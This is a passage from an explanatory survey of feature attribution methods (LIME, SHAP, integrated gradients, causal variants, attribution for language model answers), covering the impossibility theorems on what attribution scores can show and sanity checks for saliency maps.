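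The effect is just as visible in practice. *s-LIME* (2022) explains one prediction of a wine classifier at several widths. At a width of 0.1, every score was zero, probably because almost no sampled wine was close enough to count. Raising the width from 0.75, a software default that comes with no stated reason, to 100 changed the order of the features.

Random sampling adds further variation. According to *Green LIME* (2025), two runs on the same input can conflict, depending on the number of samples and the width. The problem is smaller in some settings. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, using the same patches each time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the runs' average agreement on the ranking of the top ten patches was 0.889.

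#### LIME for tables

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives mathematically what LIME's default version for tables computes. LIME divides the range of each column into four bins, each with about a quarter of the training data. To make an artificial row, it picks a bin at random for every column and draws a value from that bin. The linear formula then predicts the model's output from whether each value lies in the same bin as the original row's value.

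If the model is linear, LIME's scores are proportional to its coefficients. For any model, a column the model doesn't use gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the scores depend only on which bins the input falls into, so a tiny change that moves a value across a bin boundary can produce a completely different explanation. At certain kernel widths, the score of a column that matters can also cancel to zero, which *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes as LIME "forgetting" the feature.

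LIME picks each column's bin separately, so it ignores how columns are related, an objection that *Regional Explanations* (2026) also raises. An artificial patient might be two years old and weigh 90 kilograms. The training data contain no such patient, but the model's output for that row still affects the scores.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Applied to a model, the participants are the features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i, with n features in all, is

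φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. One can therefore calculate the same number by adding the features one by one in every possible order and averaging what i adds.

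With two inputs, there are only two orders. The table shows what a and b add in each.

| Order | Either-input model | Both-inputs model |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | a adds 1, b adds 0 | a adds 0, b adds 1 |
| b, then a | a adds 0, b adds 1 | a adds 1, b adds 0 |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Shapley values satisfy completeness because the features' contributions in any single order sum to the total change in output. They also give redundant features a share of the credit, whereas leave-one-out gives them none. But like integrated gradients, they are the same for the either-input and both-inputs models. An input changes the output when it is added first in the either-input model and when it is added last in the both-inputs model, and averaging over orders removes this difference.

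#### What averaging does to interactions

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies completeness and three other requirements: two features that always add the same amount get equal scores, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, and a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. Kumar and colleagues question the last requirement. It suits models that add up separate effects, but game theorists adopted it partly for mathematical convenience.

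One example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. If any feature is missing, the expected product is zero. Only the complete set has a nonzero value, so every feature gets an equal share of the output as its Shapley value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though one input is a hundred times the other.

Because Shapley values rely on averaging, they also don't show which change would help someone. Suppose a model computes f(x) = 2 − (x−1)² and x averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. Any change to x would lower this person's output, because 2 is the maximum, yet the high positive score could be read as a reason to raise x further.

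In the beetle example, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6. Kumar and colleagues object that people look for the necessary cause and wouldn't divide the credit at all. Whether this objection counts against Shapley values depends on what the reader wants to know. The values are a defensible division of credit, but they don't show that changing the temperature would have prevented the long wings while removing one mutation would not.

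#### How SHAP approximates the values

With ten features there are 1,024 possible sets, but with 50 words there are about 10¹⁵, far too many to run. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a family of approximations called SHAP. Its general version, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's procedure with different weights. For M features, a set that keeps k of them gets the weight

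(M − 1) / [ C(M,k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M,k) is the number of sets of size k. With ten features, a set that keeps one or nine weighs 70 times as much as a set that keeps five. The complete set and the empty set get infinite weight, which forces the formula to match both outputs exactly and so guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the coefficients of the linear formula are the Shapley values. In practice, the software samples some of the sets, so its results are estimates.

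### What "removed" means

A network with ten inputs cannot run on nine, so v(S) is undefined until we choose values to replace the missing features. One option is a fixed baseline, as in integrated gradients. The two main alternatives average the output over many values taken from the data.

*Independent filling* draws the missing values from the data without regard to the features that are present. *Conditional filling* draws them only from cases that match the present features. In symbols, where X is a random case from the data and R stands for the missing features:

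- Independent: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The literature also calls the first marginal or interventional and the second observational. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show the difference with a model that uses only the first of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and half the time both are 1. The table gives the values for the input (1, 1).

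| Features present | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The methods differ only in the third row. If x₂ is known to be 1, then x₁ must also be 1, so the expected output under conditional filling is 1. Independent filling does not use this link and leaves x₁ at its average. As a result, conditional filling gives half the credit to x₂, which the model never uses.

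Independent filling avoids this by running the model on inputs that never occur. Here it uses (1, 0), where the model f happens to behave sensibly. But two other models, g = x₁ × x₂ and h = x₂, give the same output as f for every case in the data, since the two inputs are always both 0 or both 1. With independent filling, the scores at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0) for f, (0.25, 0.25) for g and (0, 0.5) for h. These scores differ only because the models treat inputs that never occur differently. Conditional filling gives (0.25, 0.25) for all three.

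### The dispute over the right definition

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional filling, but Kernel SHAP uses independent filling as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Later researchers tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent filling was already correct and did not need improving.

Their argument depends on distinguishing a feature of a person or object from the number that someone types into the model. A patient's weight may depend on their height, but a user can type in any weight with any height. The typed numbers are the causes of the output. Setting one of them is an intervention that does not affect the others, which is what independent filling assumes. Conditional filling instead measures what someone would learn about the output from seeing the feature.

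Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion about conditional filling. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but conditional filling gave credit to the other seven. In a fairness audit, such scores could lead people to accuse a model of using a feature its developers left out.

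They also found that conditional filling can break down on finite data. If each of a patient's measurements has a value that no other patient shares, knowing any one of them identifies the patient. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but there is no clear rule for how close the values must be.

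Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a method that uses a single baseline, which they call Baseline Shapley. It always gives zero attribution to features the model doesn't use, and users can choose the baseline to suit their purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could keep the applicant's real age, so that the explanation includes only things the applicant can change. They concede that often no baseline is clearly the best.

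#### The case against both

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of filling a catch-22. Their main objection to conditional filling is that adding a redundant copy of a feature changes the scores of all the others. This happens in the both-inputs model when a and b are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. At (1, 1), conditional filling gives each a score of 0.375. If we add a column c that always equals b, the model's output is unchanged for every real case, but a's score rises to 0.417, while b and c get 0.167 each. A reader of the new scores would think a was much more important than b.

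Kumar and colleagues object to independent filling because a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is mostly an accident of training. If a dataset includes a column that is the product of two others, nearly every artificial row will violate that rule. They also cite work by Slack and others, who exploited the problem deliberately by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP produces. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

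#### Two purposes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that each definition suits a different purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, they recommend independent filling, because the applicant needs to understand the bank's model. They trained a model on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score, and set the top features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the ranking from independent filling.

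The result of this test was almost guaranteed because the model was linear on the scale being measured. In such a model, a feature's independent score is the change from setting that feature to its average, β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the coefficient and μ_i the average. The experiment confirms what the score measures, but it isn't independent evidence that the score is better.

Their second experiment used data on gene activity in leukemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model to predict it, and ranked the genes by their average scores. Conditional filling found more of the 40 than independent filling did, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a group that vary together, and conditional filling gives some of that gene's credit to the rest. But Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit from independent filling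 when they trained a different kind of linear model that spreads its coefficients over related genes.

Specialists still disagree about how to fill in a removed input. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) holds that no definition is right in general. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional filling, warns that independent filling gives misleading results when features depend strongly on each other. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that independent filling puts too much weight on a model's algebraic form. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional filling standard but notes that the required distribution is usually unknown and must be estimated.

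Independent filling seems the better choice for finding out what a particular network used, because a score for an input that the network ignores can't describe how the network works. But the user should check how far the artificial inputs are from real ones. A chart labeled "SHAP" could be based on either kind of filling, so anyone publishing one should state which.

### Effects on the model and effects in the world

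Neither kind of filling shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in reality. If a patient loses weight, their blood pressure may fall too, which would change the prediction of a model that uses only blood pressure. Independent filling gives weight no credit, because entering a different weight would not change the model's prediction. Conditional filling gives weight credit, but it would also credit a feature that blood pressure affects, or one that merely shares a cause with blood pressure.

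*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third definition for such cases. It sets the present features by intervention and lets the effects reach the missing features through the causal relations between them. In the example with f = x₁, the result depends on why x₁ and x₂ are always equal. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ does not affect x₁, and the scores are (0.5, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal to 1, and the scores are (0.25, 0.25). The data and the model are identical in all three situations, so they cannot determine which scores are correct.

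Recent methods require the user to supply a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the arrows instead of the features. This separates the part of a feature that its causes determine from the part they don't. The method assumes that the graph is given and contains no loops.

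*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts the gradient method so that each feature's path depends on its causes. The method also requires a graph without loops. It uses an auxiliary model trained to predict each feature from its causes, assuming that everything else affecting the feature simply adds to that prediction. It splits a feature's score into a direct part and a part that acts through other features. On synthetic data with known effects, it was as accurate as causal Shapley values and ran in minutes instead of hours.

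Michiels and colleagues developed the method to find genes that control other genes. Standard methods credit the controlled gene, because the network uses it directly, and miss the gene that controls it. The new method can credit a gene that the network doesn't use at all. This suits a biologist looking for causes, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the network uses. The scores still describe the network's prediction, so they are a guide to the biology only if the graph is right and the prediction responds to changes as the real outcome would.

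### Long answers from language models

A film review classifier takes one text and returns one number, but a language model may take a prompt of many pages and return several paragraphs. Anyone who wants to attribute the language model's answer to parts of the prompt must first decide what counts as a feature and what counts as the output.

#### Choosing the output

Multiplying the model's probabilities for each token of an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this as the output. The score of prompt token i is

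A_i = log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt without token i) ]

If hiding a token makes the answer a hundred times less likely, for instance, the score is log 100, or about 4.6.

A score for the whole answer adds up the changes in every token's log probability, so many small changes can outweigh one large one. Suppose the prompt asks for a formal tone and also states the date of a meeting. Removing the request for a formal tone might lower the log probability of each of the answer's 200 tokens by 0.05, for a total of 10. Removing the date might affect only the token that states the day, lowering its log probability by 4.6. The tone request would then score more than twice as high as the date, even though the date is what matters to a reader who asks why the answer says "Tuesday".

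One can score a single sentence of the answer instead, but later sentences depend on earlier ones. If the first sentence says "Tuesday", the model can copy the day from there, and removing the date from the prompt will hardly affect the probability of a second "Tuesday". Leave-one-out would then give the date almost no credit for the second mention. Letting the model write a new answer avoids this, but the wording may differ throughout, and someone has to decide how to compare the two answers.

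#### Removing words and sentences

Deleting part of a prompt can damage what remains. Deleting the first sentence of "The patient takes warfarin. It interacts with aspirin" leaves "It" with nothing to refer to. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be the missing fact or the broken text. Long prompts also repeat information, and if two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, because deleting either one leaves the other in place.

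Shilpika and colleagues average the probability of the answer over every token that could fill a position, instead of deleting the token there. Each candidate is weighted by how likely the model considers it given the rest of the prompt. This conditional filling keeps most of the substitutes natural, but it also limits the score of any predictable token. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 90% likely, the original prompt gets 90% of the weight in the average, so the token's score cannot exceed log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, however much the model relies on it. A low score may therefore mean either that the answer did not depend on the token or that the other tokens made the token predictable.

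The method needs the model's probabilities, which are easy to get from a model run locally but often not from a commercial service. It also takes a lot of computation. Computing the full average requires the answer's probability for every possible substitute for each token, so a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 would need five million evaluations. Shilpika and colleagues applied the method to eight models but only seven prompts.

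#### Whole sentences as features

Treating sentences as features reduces the number of runs. For a prompt of 40 sentences, leave-one-out needs 41 runs, one of them with the full prompt. Exact Shapley values would still need about a trillion, because there are 2⁴⁰ sets of sentences. If a service returns only text, the answer may also vary by chance from run to run.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do most of this work in advance. They collect prompts and answers from a language model and train a second network to score how well parts of a prompt fit parts of an answer, contrasting real pairs with mismatched ones so that it learns more than matching topics. They then train a third, smaller network that takes a prompt, an answer and a chosen sentence of the answer, and marks the prompt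 sentences that influenced the chosen one. Training rewards this network for marking few sentences, choosing ones that fit the chosen sentence well, and leaving out ones that fit it badly.

Once the small network is trained, explaining an answer takes one pass through it and no further calls to the language model. Rezaee and colleagues tested the approach on three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a dataset of open conversation and one of factual biographies. They describe the result as observational attribution that may point to possible causes. The small network learns which sentences tend to go together in a model's prompts and answers, so it could mark a sentence that fits the answer well but that the model ignored in this case. To check whether the model used the sentence, a user would still have to remove it and run the language model again.

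## Proofs of what attribution scores cannot determine

At a = b = 1, integrated gradients and Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input in both toy models, but removing a changes the output of only the both-inputs model.

Suppose someone sees only the scores and has to say whether removing input a would change the output. The two models have identical scores, so the person must answer "yes" with the same probability p for both. They are then right about the both-inputs model with probability p and about the either-input model with probability 1 − p. Their average accuracy over the two models is 1/2 whatever p is, the same as if they had tossed a coin without looking at the scores.

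### Scores that do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to neural networks and to almost any question about how the output responds near a given input. The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness here means that the feature scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

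The theorem treats the user as someone testing a hypothesis. A loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. A "rising" hypothesis describes how the output changes as income moves by up to δ in either direction, with all other features fixed, and a "falling" hypothesis describes the opposite pattern. The applicant looks at the scores and either keeps or rejects the rising hypothesis, tossing a coin if they like. Specificity is the probability that they keep it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that they reject it when the falling hypothesis is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. The theorem is then

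specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

An applicant who ignores the scores and rejects the rising hypothesis with some fixed probability gets a sum of exactly 1.

The result requires the baseline to include some values of the feature more than δ away from the applicant's own. For each hypothesis, the set of possible models must also contain models that behave as the hypothesis describes within δ of the input and follow straight lines outside that range. Moderately large networks built from max(0, z) can do this, so this second condition holds unless the applicant knows that the model is simpler.

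### Changing the model somewhere else

One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. If the input is 5 and the baseline is 0, completeness alone fixes the score at f(5) − f(0). The table describes four models whose outputs follow straight lines between the values shown.

| Model | f(0) | f(4) | f(5) | f(6) | Score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
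| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have the same score, but raising the input from 5 to 6 raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C have identical outputs for inputs between 4 and 6, but their scores differ because their outputs differ near the baseline.

The general proof works the same way. Given any behaviour near the input and any score, one can keep that behaviour and change the function farther away until its average over the baseline produces the score. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, since if a model uses only one of them, that input gets the same score as before and the rest get zero. So for any two hypotheses about behaviour near the input, there are two models, one fitting each hypothesis, with identical scores. If the user rejects the rising hypothesis with probability p on seeing those scores, specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity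 at most p.

The theorem shows that attribution scores satisfying completeness and linearity don't determine how the model behaves near the input. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both properties, so Sarpong and Commey are not quite right to summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Model B shows that a positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and model C shows that a score of zero does not imply that the output ignores the feature. People often make both inferences from heat maps, but neither is valid without further assumptions. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second in a 2021 analysis of cancer trial eligibility rules by Ruishan Liu and others, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. That conclusion may have been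 correct, but the Shapley values could not establish it.

A plain gradient works better in this example. At 5 it is 1 for A and C, −1 for B and 0 for D, which correctly describes the effect of small changes in every case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient can always distinguish a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does. Scores that satisfy completeness must account for the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline, so the model's behaviour far from the input affects them.

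### Are the bad cases rare?

One objection is that the theorem measures how well a user does on the worst possible model. Nobody trains networks to make heat maps fail, and heat maps might be more reliable for the models that ordinary training produces.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply by averaging over a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, if n = 2, the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, then the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

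Their statement of the result leaves out a condition. The only condition it gives is that the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between 0.5 and 1. A single baseline of 0.8 meets this for n = 2, but the signs then differ for only about 2% of models. The result does hold if the baseline averages zero, which is common because developers often shift each column of data to average zero. Still, the failure rate depends a good deal on the baseline.

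The experiments are more persuasive. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (on wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the ages of shellfish) and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each and picked 20 test inputs. To measure how a network behaved, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether one could tell from the attribution scores if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

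SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, though not reliably. On images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing. Using movements of between 1% and 50% instead of 10% gave similar results.

I would not judge heat maps of photographs in general by the image results, because few people use a heat map to learn what happens when a single pixel gets slightly brighter.

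The tabular results matter more because people do use attribution scores to try to answer questions such as whether a slightly higher income would help.

### What would restore the inference

If the model is known to be linear, the scores show how it behaves. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, work out how much less a user can know about the model and still get an informative explanation. They start with all the functions that the user considers possible and keep those that match the model's prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if discarding the functions that don't match the explanation leaves a less complex set, meaning one whose functions are less able to fit random labels.

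For linear functions, the prediction and the gradient at one point determine the whole function, so the gradient is highly informative. If the function can deviate from a straight line by tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient is no longer informative, because at a given point it may reflect only the wiggles, which hardly affect any prediction. The gradient is also uninformative for the set of all differentiable functions, and SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size.

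Günther and colleagues prove that several assumptions restore informativeness:

- For gradients, it is enough to know that the function's slopes and curvature are small.
- For SHAP values, it is enough to know that the decision tree is shallow.
- Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

This partly answers the worst-case objection, because the negative results for gradients hold for every function in the set, not just a few contrived ones. But the results depend on which functions the user is willing to rule out. If training reliably produced smooth networks and someone could verify this, gradients would be informative. The standard is also demanding, because it requires an explanation to be informative about other inputs. A gradient that fails this standard still gives the correct slope at its own point.

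A well-defined question often has a more direct answer, which is to run the model on the changed inputs. For a single change, one extra run is enough. For a feature that can take many values, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether the output depends on it. Suppose the output changes by at least ε somewhere within distance δ of the input, and never changes more than L times as fast as the feature. Then n runs at random points detect the change with probability

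1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs succeed about 92% of the time. The test produces no false alarms, because a model that ignores the feature gives the same output in every run. Without the limit L, the change could be confined to a spike too narrow to find, and L may be hard to establish for a large network. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features and the same values of L, ε and δ, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting the change about 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

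### Useful advice can't always be stable

People who receive an unfavourable decision often want recourse, meaning advice on what they could change to get a better one. It also seems reasonable to want similar people to receive similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can guarantee both.

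Two requirements on attribution scores can conflict. The first, a minimal standard for useful advice, is that whenever a person can reach a good enough outcome through a change they are able to make, the scores point in the direction of some such change. The second is stability, which means that the scores vary continuously with the input. For any reasonable way of measuring benefit, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements.

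The model f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by 1 and can move x by up to 2. When x is below −0.75, only moving left achieves this, so the score must be negative. When x is above 0.75, only moving right does, so the score must be positive. In between, either direction works, but a score that changes continuously from negative to positive must pass through zero somewhere in that range, and there it gives no direction. SmoothGrad's score for this model is 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

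Fokkema and colleagues also demonstrated the theorem on profile pictures. A program accepted a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background was large enough. In one rejected picture, the two were equally bright. Making the background either darker or lighter would have helped, but gradient methods scored every pixel zero, and the LIME and SHAP maps were equally flat.

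A method can avoid this by choosing one direction of change and accepting that its explanations will jump between similar inputs. Counterfactual explanations, which present a similar input with a better outcome, always provide recourse when it is available, but they can recommend opposite changes to two nearly identical people. A method could instead list all the directions that work. The conflict does not arise for some models, such as linear classifiers, or more generally when the inputs with a favourable outcome form a convex region, because each person then has a single nearest favourable input.

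This theorem is broader than that of Bilodeau and colleagues in one respect, because it covers every attribution method, including gradients. But the conflict arises only where the right direction switches. Near such a switch, useful advice has to change abruptly, so an abrupt change in a gradient map is not always a defect of the method.

### Ranking correlated features

Instability can also come from retraining. If two columns of a table carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either, and chance in training may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine what this means for rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value. They consider three requirements for a ranking:

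- It agrees with the model, so a feature that is more important to the model ranks higher.
- It stays the same when the developer retrains the model with a different random seed.
- It puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

No ranking can be free of ties, stable across training runs, and consistent with each run's feature importance if some runs make feature j more important than k and others do the reverse. A ranking without ties must place one above the other, say j above k. If it is stable, it keeps that order for every run and contradicts the runs in which k is more important.

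The importance of this argument depends on how often training runs disagree in this way. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither, each should rank above the other in half of the runs. Caraker and colleagues observed a flip rate of 48% in a breast cancer dataset and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified 305 theorems in this work, and writing them for Lean exposed two inconsistencies in the original assumptions. The main theorem assumes only that training runs disagree. The formulas for the size of the disagreement rely on simplified assumptions about training, which fit less well. For boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the basic formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the model uses the favoured one 5.26 times as often as the other.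 The measured ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training several models, averaging their importance scores, and reporting a tie where the difference between two features is unreliable. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, pairs of related features swapped places in 18.7% of comparisons between single models, but in only 3.7% when each ranking came from an average of 25 models. Recomputing SHAP values on resampled data for one model did not help. In the breast cancer data, the least stable pair still swapped places about 30% of the time with 25 models, and stopped only with 50.

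Such an average describes what models of this kind tend to learn, which suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements predict a disease. But a bank that has to explain its deployed model needs that model's own scores, even if a retrained model would have different ones. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines the same concern in individual cases by comparing the explanations of models that make the same prediction.

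### When methods disagree

Different methods can also give different scores for the same model and input. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 had run into such disagreements. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

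Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. This is a strict measure, because one extra word near the top shifts every word below it down. The methods agreed more on which words were in the top 11, in any order, with agreement reaching 61% for gradients and gradient times input.

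On photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on whether a feature was a patch of the image or a single pixel. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement when it ranked the features of a credit risk model by overall importance under SHAP and LIME. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten features, but the order of those eight agreed only weakly (a Kendall's τ of 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few features). LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned their home, came eleventh under SHAP.

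Leave-one-out and Shapley values give different scores for the either-input model, and both are correct because they measure different quantities.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that much of the disagreement follows this kind of pattern. They prove that eight popular methods, including all six that Krishna and colleagues compared, amount to fitting a linear formula to the model near the input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the fit. Gradients and SmoothGrad add small amounts of noise to the input, while gradient times input and integrated gradients scale the input down towards zero. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data, methods within each pair agreed strongly, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues also prove that if the model is not linear, a formula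 that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another, so no method can be best in every neighbourhood.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between comparable methods to how they fill in missing features and how they count interactions. Different ways of filling in features can cause disagreement even when a model has no interactions, as they did for the model f = x₁.

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) draw the harsher conclusion that definitions of a feature's "importance" can't all be capturing the same idea, because they are not equivalent. In contrast, several very different definitions of what a computer can compute turned out to be equivalent, which suggested that mathematicians had captured the right idea. Bordt and colleagues want each explanation method to come with a plain question that it answers.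 Counterfactual explanations already answer the question of what would need to change to get a different prediction.

Disagreement between two methods indicates an error when both are supposed to compute the same quantity. If two programs estimate Shapley values for the same output, with the same baseline and the same way of filling in missing features, any difference between them must come from sampling, approximation or a bug. When the methods compute different quantities, a user has to decide which question matters before choosing between the answers. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners in 86% of responses either fell back on arbitrary rules, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

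Checking whether several methods agree does not reliably solve this problem either, because integrated gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on both toy models.

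## How attributions are tested for faithfulness

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which inputs mattered to a network would not need a method for estimating their importance. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. Some scramble the network's weights and check that the attributions change. Others delete the highlighted inputs and measure how the output changes, or train a network on data with a planted feature that reveals the answer and check whether the attributions highlight it. These tests often give different results about which methods are good.

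### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. In the first test, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting at the output, and recomputed the heat map at each step. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing what the correctly trained network learned about digits.

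When the model's weights were randomized, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. When the labels were random, guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues compared these heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks places where brightness changes abruptly. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembles some of the heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The object a classifier names often has clear outlines, so people can easily mistake a drawing of those outlines for an explanation of the classifier's decision.

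The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores changed. The ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original, but when the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outline survives because the factor x_i − x′_i doesn't depend on the weights. With a black baseline, the map for a white digit on a black background therefore always shows the digit's shape. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, left this factor out. This cut the similarity between the maps before and after randomization by about half, and the maps looked random from the third layer on. They also ran the test on a BERT model that classified film reviews. Those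 maps changed even with the factor included, because a word's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding entries, in which positive and negative terms cancel. A method that fails this test on images may therefore pass it on text.

#### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of the sanity checks depended largely on the choice of images. Each image in the digit dataset contains only a digit. A trained network uses the digit, and an untrained one may respond to any shape in the image, so correct maps for both could highlight the digit.

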